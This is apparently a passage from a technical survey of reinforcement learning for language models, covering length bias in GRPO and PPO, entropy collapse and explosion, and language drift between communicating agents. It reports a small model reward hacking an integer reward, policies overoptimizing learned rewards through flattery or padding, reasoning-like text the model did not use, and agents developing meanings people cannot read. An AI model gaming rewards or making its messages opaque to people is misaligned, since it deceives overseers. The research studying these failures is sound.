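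Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.05, a weaker KL penalty gave a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the models collapsed before they reached their best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

The researchers suspected the value network, whose prediction error rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. This timing doesn't establish the cause, because a network that predicts rewards will also make large errors when the rewards suddenly change. Changing the value network's learning rate made little difference. The researchers then went back to a checkpoint from three iterations before the failure, started a fresh value network, and trained it for one iteration before resuming the policy's training. The policy reached a much higher reward than before but usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations.

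### Dividing the loss by the length

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so every token carries the response's advantage divided by its length. Take a group of four rollouts, two correct and two wrong. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Rollout | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
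| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Training pushes the probability of each token in the short answer ten times as hard as that of each token in the long one, down if the answer is wrong and up if it is correct. Wrong answers therefore tend to become longer and correct answers shorter.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in their paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It may explain some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during reinforcement learning, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and kept accuracy at the same level. They also found the division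 by length in several popular open-source PPO programs, some of which had it before GRPO existed. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account, since training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. The bias seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, and the performance differences look much the same with the unbiased loss. Length can also grow without the division. The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give omits it, and their chat models' responses still doubled in length.

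Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor. They are right, and each rollout in the table contributes a total of +1 or −1 whatever its length. But the policy picks one token at a time, including the token that ends the response, and dividing by length changes how strongly training affects each of those choices.

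The table also shows why the bias doesn't necessarily change the average length. The pushes on the two short answers cancel, as do those on the two long ones, so at first training only changes which answers are short. The average shifts when either the positive or the negative pushes outweigh the other.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this happens in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio per response and clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. They set the clipping range from 0.998 to 1.0025. Because the lower limit is closer to 1, responses with negative advantages reach it sooner and drop out of the update. Positive advantages then dominate, and those favor short answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with both algorithms under otherwise identical settings. Its answers grew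 longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. On text problems, it raised the average response length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. Longer answers did not come with such large improvements in the chat experiments.

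### A similar bias in PPO

In PPO the dilution works differently, because the advantage varies from token to token. The reward arrives only at the last token. Let R be the difference between that reward and the value network's last prediction. PPO passes R back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor λ at each step (a different λ from the penalty above). With the usual λ = 0.95, the weights on R across all tokens add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the response is. If the program averages over T tokens, R contributes about 20R/T to the average advantage. For a wrong answer with R = −1, that is −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

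The proof assumes that the value network's predictions barely change from one token to the next. In a 1,000-token response, changes of more than a thousandth of R per token could outweigh the effect in the worst case. Setting λ to 1 removes the dilution, but the prediction errors add up over the response and training becomes less stable.

To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, which they call direct evidence of the effect. The evidence is weaker than that, because the loss formula divides by length, so longer answers would have a smaller loss whatever made them longer.

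In contrast, GRPO shortened responses on unsolvable problems, soon to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty remained. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that responses shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller penalty. That can be only part of the explanation, since an unchanged model has a KL of zero at any length.

### Training problems and format rewards

The choice of training problems can determine whether answers shrink or grow. The GSPO run in which answer length collapsed used ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems, the same model's answers grew longer under the same algorithm, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning the added problems require. Training shortens answers when short ones are usually enough to earn the reward, and lengthens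 them when only long solutions succeed. The bias in the loss also affects length.

The collapse in length did not make the model less accurate. Across six tests of reasoning with images, the GSPO model whose answers had shrunk averaged 43.6%, the same as the GSPO model whose answers had grown, compared with 39.2% for the untrained model. LUSPO scored about two points higher than GSPO with either set of training data, so the loss function had some effect on quality.

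Small models can fail in a more obvious way. Le, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and a limit of 200 tokens. In one setup, they rewarded correct answers, the required layout and the inclusion of an integer. In the run they describe, responses shrank to little more than digits, some only about 10 tokens long. The integer reward rose sharply while correctness did not improve. This is reward hacking, and it was likely because the model was too weak to earn the correctness reward often.

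A second setup added a reward based on response length, and the same model's answers reached the token limit early in training. None of its rewards increased, so the long answers were not exploiting any of them. Length can also surge shortly before numerical errors cause a run to fail, so a policy may write up to its limit even when long answers don't increase its reward.

Alam and Rastogi (2025) found in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* that a small format reward was enough to keep responses from shrinking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 5 to 16 numbers, which is the longest selection that keeps the original order and always rises. When they rewarded only the final count, the model dropped its reasoning within a few updates and gave terse answers. When they gave a 10% weight to the format, which included a marked section for reasoning, responses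 stayed about as long as before training.

Yet both models were about equally accurate. Neither got better at naming the numbers in the subsequence, and simple features of the list, such as how often neighboring numbers rise, predicted most of the variation in their answers. Both had apparently learned to estimate the count. Nearly every response from the model with the format reward contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. The format reward preserved text that looked like reasoning, and the shorter answers left out little that the model had used to reach its answer.

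### Telling compression from collapse

Shortening is healthy if the model solves the same problems with less text. Some shortening happens automatically as accuracy improves. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. If its accuracy rose from 83% to 95% and these averages stayed the same, its overall average would fall from about 4,900 tokens to 3,900.

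They also shortened answers deliberately, with further PPO training on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Averaged over four tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The average rose because accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved by 12.5 points, which outweighed drops of one to three points on each of the three mathematics tests. The researchers also picked checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, so longer training might have done more damage.

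Length by itself can't separate the two cases. Li and colleagues compared several ways of limiting it after 800 training steps:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no limit on length | 87.2 | 5,788 | 41.0 | 12,885 |
| Cutoff at 4,000 tokens | 86.5 | 1,438 | 32.5 | 3,419 |
| Penalty on long correct answers | 60.5 | 1,265 | 41.3 | 10,412 |
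| GR³ | 88.7 | 2,405 | 44.0 | 8,760 |

On MATH-500, the cutoff and the penalty produced answers of similar length, but accuracy barely changed with the cutoff and fell by 27 points with the penalty. On the harder AIME problems, only the cutoff reduced accuracy. The penalty probably hurt the easier problems because nearly all rollouts for them are correct, so the rollouts differ mainly in length. GR³ avoids this by discarding groups in which every rollout earns the full reward.

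An accuracy check on shortened answers therefore needs problems of varying difficulty. It also helps to read the responses, since Lin and colleagues could recognize their failing models by the unfinished sentences. Accuracy at a single checkpoint can still be misleading because it may drop later. In one run with a single training example, length fell before accuracy did.

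## Entropy: how the policy's choices narrow or dissolve

Training also changes a policy's next-token entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. In many runs with verifiable rewards, entropy drops quickly, and when it nears zero the policy's responses to a prompt become almost identical, a failure called entropy collapse. In other runs, entropy climbs until the tokens are close to random, which is called an entropy explosion. The same update rule can cause both failures, and a short calculation shows whether a given update raises or lowers entropy.

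### Why a reward changes entropy

A language model computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Differentiating the entropy H with respect to the logit of token a gives

∂H/∂z_a = −π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

A small update changes each logit by some amount Δz_a. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding up over the vocabulary gives the change in entropy. Because H is minus the average of log π, the sum is a covariance in which each token counts in proportion to its probability:

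ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz_a)

So entropy falls if the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. How far each logit moves depends on the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the probabilities, a logit moves by the learning rate η times the token's advantage, and

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

A policy that chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.802 nats, because the log-probabilities are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303 and their probability-weighted average is −0.802. In this example, one token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If the rewarded token is the most likely one, the covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.7 · (−0.357) − 0.7 · (−0.802) = +0.31, and entropy falls. If it is the least likely, the covariance is 0.1 · (−2.303) − 0.1 ·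 (−0.802) = −0.15, and entropy rises. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.031 nats in the first case and a rise of 0.015 in the second, and an exact calculation gives 0.032 and 0.015. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability, which shrinks the covariances to +0.10 and −0.03 but does not change their signs.

In practice each rollout contains only one sampled token at each position. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, work out the effect of a single sampled token a with advantage A:

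ΔH ≈ −ηA · [π(a)(log π(a) + H) − B]

B is the average of π(a)(log π(a) + H) over all tokens, again weighted by probability. For the three tokens above, the change in entropy per unit of learning rate is:

| Probability of the sampled token | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| 0.2 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | +0.32 | −0.32 |

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) states the top row as a general rule: when the sampled token is likely enough, positive advantages lower entropy and negative ones raise it. For unlikely tokens, the effects reverse.

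To first order, entropy falls only if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. Entropy collapse is often explained by likely tokens being sampled, and therefore reinforced, more often, but the table shows that this is not enough. The most likely token is sampled seven times in ten, but each time it changes entropy less than a rare token does. If every sampled token had an advantage of +1, the average effect would be 0.7 · (−0.14) + 0.2 · 0.33 + 0.1 · 0.32, which is zero. Likely tokens usually do have higher advantages, because a model's confident answers are more often right. A majority-vote reward creates the same correlation even when the majority is wrong.

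### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or any other control on entropy. Entropy fell towards zero in all of them. Averaged over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy R on held-out problems followed the curve

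R = −a · exp(H) + b

with values of a and b that depend on the model and its training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, the formula has accuracy rising in a straight line as the number of choices falls. That number cannot go below 1, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. With the invented values a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 31% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 47% at 0.1, and never more than 50%.

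Using a fit to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different training algorithms gave the same fitted coefficients.

It is reasonable to expect some ceiling, because if all rollouts for a prompt are the same, they earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. But the fit does not show that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change fast and then level off, and a curve with two free coefficients will fit many such pairs. Cui and colleagues themselves point to other projects in which entropy behaved differently, and they do not call the relationship universal.

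Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested it more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus for entropy that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of 0.37 nats. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and passed that of the standard run. They also compared many other variants, all with four gradient steps per batch. The accuracies here are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

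| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy bonus below 0.37 nats | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower lower clipping limit | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

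Final entropy varies by a factor of about 60 across the runs, while accuracy per attempt varies by only three points and shows no clear relation to entropy. The number of problems solved in 64 attempts, shown in the last column, does follow entropy. The three runs that ended near 0.02 nats solved fewer problems than the three that kept more entropy. Entropy seems to affect how many problems the policy can solve at all more than it affects the quality of a typical answer.

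The training data matters too. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on two different sets of 616 problems, with one update per batch. The runs ended with almost the same entropy, 0.024 and 0.029 nats, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 41.2%.

Low entropy also leads to overconfidence. After GRPO training, the model assigned higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. A small entropy bonus reduced this effect, while rewarding low entropy made it worse.

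### Which uncertainty disappears

Some of the fall in entropy is simply the disappearance of wrong answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole responses by whether the response is correct. With ρ for the share of correct responses,

H = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong)

where h(ρ) is the uncertainty about correctness itself, at most 0.69 nats. There are more ways to be wrong than right, and in their experiments the wrong responses had several times the entropy of the correct ones. Suppose the values are 60 and 20 nats. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy drops from 52.5 to 28.5 nats, although the correct responses are as varied as before. Huang and colleagues suggest that this accounts for part of the link between entropy and accuracy that Cui and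 colleagues found.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reached a similar view after comparing six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all 12 trained models, next-token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones. One objective drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems. The objectives' accuracy ranking changed with model size and test, and it did not match their entropy ranking. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between objectives mean little. Even so, a developer who sees entropy falling needs to know whether the correct solutions are also becoming less varied.

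### Holding entropy up by targeting covariance

If a few tokens with large covariance do most of the damage, weakening their updates should be enough. Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to do so. Clip-Cov discards the updates for a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the methods' page in the manual of a widely used training program, gives their average scores on seven mathematics tests:

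| Model | GRPO | Higher upper clipping limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Other groups have not found the same advantage at 7 billion parameters. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Cov matched standard GRPO at 45.0% and KL-Cov scored 43.5%, though both methods solved more problems than GRPO within 64 attempts. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 43.0% for Clip-Cov, 44.5% for KL-Cov and 44.2% for Dr. GRPO. The large gains in the table come from the 32-billion-parameter model, a size that neither comparison includes.

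Jin and colleagues also ran a control that discarded the updates for as many tokens as Clip-Cov does, but picked the tokens at random from those with positive advantages. Accuracy was 44.9%, practically the same as with Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov kept more entropy, 0.21 nats compared with 0.06, so choosing tokens by covariance affected entropy but made little difference to accuracy.

Clip-Cov does not reliably prevent collapse. In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run with the method, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses ran to the token limit, and the share containing a marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout had failed, the rewards no longer differed, so the model had little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a Clip-Cov run with the opposite length problem,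 which improved early before its response length collapsed. It also reports runs in which low entropy was productive, and advises reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

### How well covariance predicts real training

Cui and colleagues checked their theory on Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve looked much like the curve of the fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five training setups, using the formulas for both the ordinary and the natural gradient. They found a generally weak correlation between covariance and the change in entropy.

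The optimizer is the suspected cause. The derivation assumes each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, but language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales every weight's step using running averages of past gradients. The logits then no longer move in proportion to the advantages.

Yu and colleagues later found that covariance predicted the direction of the change in entropy between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, excluding transitions in which training had failed. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result because the two groups used different covariances. Yu and colleagues put the measured changes in the logits into the formula, while Jin and colleagues used the advantage as a stand-in for those changes. The link from logits to entropy follows from calculus and should hold for any optimizer as long as the steps are small, but AdamW can break the link from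 advantages to logits. Together, the results fit the optimizer explanation, although only a comparison with plain gradient steps would confirm it.

Two other differences make Yu and colleagues' test easier to pass. It required predicting only the direction of the change, so if entropy fell in most of the 44 cases, always predicting a fall would also have scored well. It also compared checkpoints, while Jin and colleagues followed entropy from step to step, where it fluctuates noticeably. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) bases its method on the same first-order approximation and cites earlier work in which the approximation closely tracked the exact change. In designing a training method, the advantages alone are a poor guide to how entropy will change at the next step.

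### Clipping and sampling noise

The clipping in PPO and GRPO also changes entropy, because it stops updates to rare tokens after a smaller change in logit than it does for common ones. At ε = 0.2, a rewarded token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit of 0.012 when its logit has risen by 0.18, while a token at 0.7 reaches its limit of 0.84 after a rise of 0.81. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens more, which lowers entropy. When the advantage is negative, the rare token reaches its lower limit after its logit has fallen by 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the common token, so the lower limit raises entropy by reducing how much probability rare tokens lose.

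Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested both effects with random rewards and with true ones. Random rewards have no systematic relation to a token's probability, so the covariance averages to zero and the effect of clipping is easier to see. In training with true rewards on mathematics, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. True rewards also lowered entropy independently of clipping, and the researchers attribute this to the suppression of wrong reasoning.

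Small changes to the limits on the importance ratio can have large effects on entropy. Standard GRPO keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, which left a final entropy of 0.018 nats in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 left 0.54 nats, thirty times as much, and raising the lower limit to 0.88 left 0.047 nats.

More updates per batch strengthen the clipping limits' effect on entropy, whether that effect is to lower it or raise it. Clipping has no effect on the first update, because every probability ratio is then 1. With the standard limits, entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 nats with four. With the upper limit at 1.28, extra updates made entropy rise faster.

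Clipping may also explain the most extreme pair of results in Jin and colleagues' comparison, an entropy of 0.015 nats from training only on advantages of zero or more and 0.884 nats from training only on advantages of zero or less. The clipping differs between the two because only the upper limit applies to positive advantages and only the lower one to negative advantages. The covariance does not explain the gap, because it has the same sign in both cases: correct responses gain relative to wrong ones whether training rewards only the correct responses or penalizes only the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to likely tokens being sampled more often, but that effect cancels to first order, as the three-token example shows.

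Huang and colleagues describe a further cause, which operates even when the average update is zero, as it is when every response earns the same reward. Each update depends on which responses the policy happened to sample, so the probabilities wander at random. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and noise moves the first to 0.8 or 0.6 equally often. Its average probability stays at 0.7, but entropy goes from 0.61 nats to either 0.50 or 0.67, an average of 0.59. Over many updates, this noise lowers entropy.

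To test this, the researchers trained a model with a reward of −1 for every response. According to the theory, entropy should fall overall, because occasional sharp drops outweigh the increases from most updates, which penalize likely responses. The researchers did observe pronounced drops. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does when it computes advantages, slowed the loss of entropy while the training reward ended up at a similar level. This fits the theory, because the baseline makes the updates less noisy.

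The proof applies only when entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. With two tokens and one logit each, this condition holds only while the more likely token has a probability below about 82%. In many of a language model's next-token choices, the top token's probability is higher than that, so noise does not necessarily lower entropy at every position or step.

### When entropy explodes

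Entropy rose sharply in all four of the collapses that YSS and colleagues recorded. They estimated the effect of every token's update on entropy with a formula like the one for a single sampled token above, and added up the estimates over training. Before the collapse, this running total followed the measured entropy, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.95. These correlations do not settle the dispute over covariance, because two quantities that both drift upward will correlate strongly even if their individual steps do not match.

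Their interventions are stronger evidence. One filter discarded every update whose estimate, excluding the learning rate, exceeded a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2. All four runs with this filter stayed stable for as long as the researchers followed them. A two-sided filter also discarded updates with estimates below −0.1, and all four runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, the unfiltered run began to fail at roughly step 500 and the run with the two-sided filter at about step 250. The two-sided filter removes more updates than the first, so training on fewer updates cannot by itself explain the first filter's stability.

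The three-token table shows why the two-sided filter does harm. A threshold of 0.2 removes the rewards for the two less likely tokens. Adding the threshold of −0.1 leaves only the penalty on the most likely token, which raises entropy. Some of the damage may therefore come from setting the thresholds at unequal distances from zero. That can't be the whole cause, because Qwen3-4B also collapsed sooner on the question-answering task, where the thresholds were −0.1 and 0.1.

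These results seem at odds with those of Cui and colleagues, whose models all lost entropy, but the settings differed. Cui and colleagues used the standard clipping limits, while YSS and colleagues deliberately chose configurations that collapse, using versions of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a raised upper limit. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising that limit alone made entropy rise instead of fall. The filter is a remedy for runs with rising entropy, and would presumably speed up the loss in a run that is already losing entropy.

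An entropy bonus can directly cause entropy to explode. When Jiang and colleagues added the average next-token entropy, multiplied by 0.005, to the objective for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy exploded at step 40. On a competition problem, the probabilities for the first token became nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the solution became a string of mostly meaningless tokens. With a multiplier of 0.001, entropy did not explode.

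A large vocabulary makes this easy to trigger. Suppose a policy puts all its probability on one token, then moves 1% of it elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, entropy rises by 0.17 nats, about three times as much, so the bonus rewards noise more than a real alternative. The damage also accumulates over the response. With a 1% chance of a random token at each position, only about one in 23,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens would contain no random tokens. Each stray token also makes the text that follows less certain, which Jiang and colleagues suggest sets off a chain reaction.

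Jiang and colleagues therefore count entropy only among the most probable tokens and only at the positions where the policy is most uncertain. Their method, SIREN, pulls this entropy towards its starting level instead of rewarding ever more of it. SIREN's accuracy averaged 46.1% over five tests, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. Scoring the model's most common answer among several attempts gave 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7%, respectively. As in Jin and colleagues' results, preserving entropy helped more across several attempts than in a single one.

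### High entropy under a faulty reward

All these experiments used automatic checks of correct answers. It might seem that an entropy bonus would also protect against a faulty reward, since it stops the policy from settling on a single overrated response. Comparing the bonus with the KL penalty suggests otherwise. If there are N possible texts, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over them is log N − H. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalizing distance from random text. With α for the size of the bonus, the best possible policy is

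π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

This is the optimum under a KL penalty with the reference policy left out. Suppose two texts earn the same score, but the original model is a million times less likely to write one of them. The optimal policy keeps that ratio under a KL penalty but writes both texts equally often under an entropy bonus. A learned reward is least reliable on texts unlike those the original model writes, so replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the restraint where errors are most likely. Training stops short of this optimum, as it does with the KL penalty, but the bonus still pushes the policy toward it.

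A policy can also exploit a reward in many ways at once. If a reward model overrates flattery or length, a policy that flatters and pads in varied ways has high entropy but low quality.

Experiments from 2025 support this. Researchers trained language models of several sizes against learned rewards, using an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty. The models often overoptimized, and their distance from the starting point changed erratically. In some setups this happened even at low learning rates, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. Stronger entropy regularization coincided with the onset of overoptimization and did not prevent it. Some runs with the bonus remained stable, but the researchers concluded that the bonus was not the reason.

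## Language drift: from agents that talk to each other to reasoning traces

Language drift occurs when a trained model's language departs from ordinary human form or meaning. It can make a policy's output impossible for people to follow even when length and entropy stay normal. Unlike the meaningless text that follows an entropy explosion, drifted text is often still usable by another model, or by the same model a few lines later. Researchers first studied drift in pairs of small networks that sent each other messages to complete a task.

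### A private English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then practiced on each other and were rewarded according to the value of the items they won. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one agent and updated the other on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

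Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure the divergence directly. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both agents learned their half of the job from transcribed talks before the game began. In the game, the first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, so the reward never refers to the quality of the English. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences match a human translation:

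| Training in the game | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both agents trained without extra rewards, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Training only the second agent raised the German score by 6 points, so most of the improvement did not need the drift. Messages tended to be too long because the first agent gained nothing by ending them. The researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence, so long messages do not explain the fall in the English score.

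The English became ungrammatical and repetitive. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times, yet the second agent correctly produced the German for an older man. Some words also changed meaning. One model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although no training data connected the two words.

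The language-model reward in the table is the log-probability of the message under a separate model of English trained on Wikipedia. The picture reward measures how well the message identifies the photograph that the original sentence describes. Rewarding probable English restored grammar more than meaning. The agent's recall of articles and similar words (how often it produced the one in the human translation) rose from 57% to 72%, but its recall of nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and of verbs from 17% to 18%. Adding the picture reward raised noun recall to 43% and verb recall to 26%.

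A language model can also preserve meaning without a picture reward. When the model was trained on image captions, the kind of text used in the game, the English score reached 25, higher than the Wikipedia model achieved with a picture reward. Every extra reward also improved the German, probably because the second agent had learned to read real English and could use it better than an invented code.

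### Fluent messages with hidden meanings

A message can go wrong in its grammar, in its literal meaning or in what a listener takes from it. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) calls these structural, semantic and pragmatic drift, and proposes measures for each. Structural drift lowers the message's log-probability under a general language model, and semantic drift lowers it under a language model that also sees the picture the message describes. Pragmatic drift is the gap between how well the speaker's training partner understands its messages and how well people do.

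In their game, a speaker describes one of two similar pictures and the listener has to pick it out, so guessing succeeds half the time:

| Speaker | Partner's success | People's success | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
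| Reward only, from scratch | 98% | 50% | not reported |
| Frozen captioning model, reward trains the choice of caption | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The speaker trained from scratch communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people who read its messages did no better than chance. The KL penalty prevented most of the structural drift, yet people still understood the penalized speaker less often than the one trained only on captions. Training the penalized speaker with a fixed listener raised people's success from 69% to 75%.

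The last row of the table shows the researchers' main remedy. They froze the captioning model, had it write 20 captions per picture, and used the reward only to train a component that chooses among them. The reward therefore can't alter the captioning model's English, but the method fails if none of the 20 captions suits the task.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when people wrote every message. In another experiment, the speaker chose among human captions, so its messages were fluent and true. When only the choosing component learned, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the partner did so 88% of the time. When training also updated both agents' image-processing networks, the partner's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although Mike wore a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess. The partner chose correctly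 because the two agents had developed some extra meaning for the phrase, which no check of grammar or literal accuracy would catch.

### Keeping the old meanings

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took a remedy from research on how human languages pass between generations. They copy the agent to make a teacher, train the teacher on the task reward for a while, and have it write messages for a set of sentences. The original agent, the student, then imitates those messages for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. Brief imitation is meant to pass on regular patterns and leave out many of the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, a language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's.

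In their version of the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to drop steeply each time while the German score kept rising, so ordinary training still caused drift.

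A simpler remedy adds imitation of human text to every update, but the weight on imitation is hard to choose. At a weight of 0.1, the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German scores were 0.9 and 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), combined the two methods after finding that the simpler remedy can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning makes the agent worse at predicting human text.

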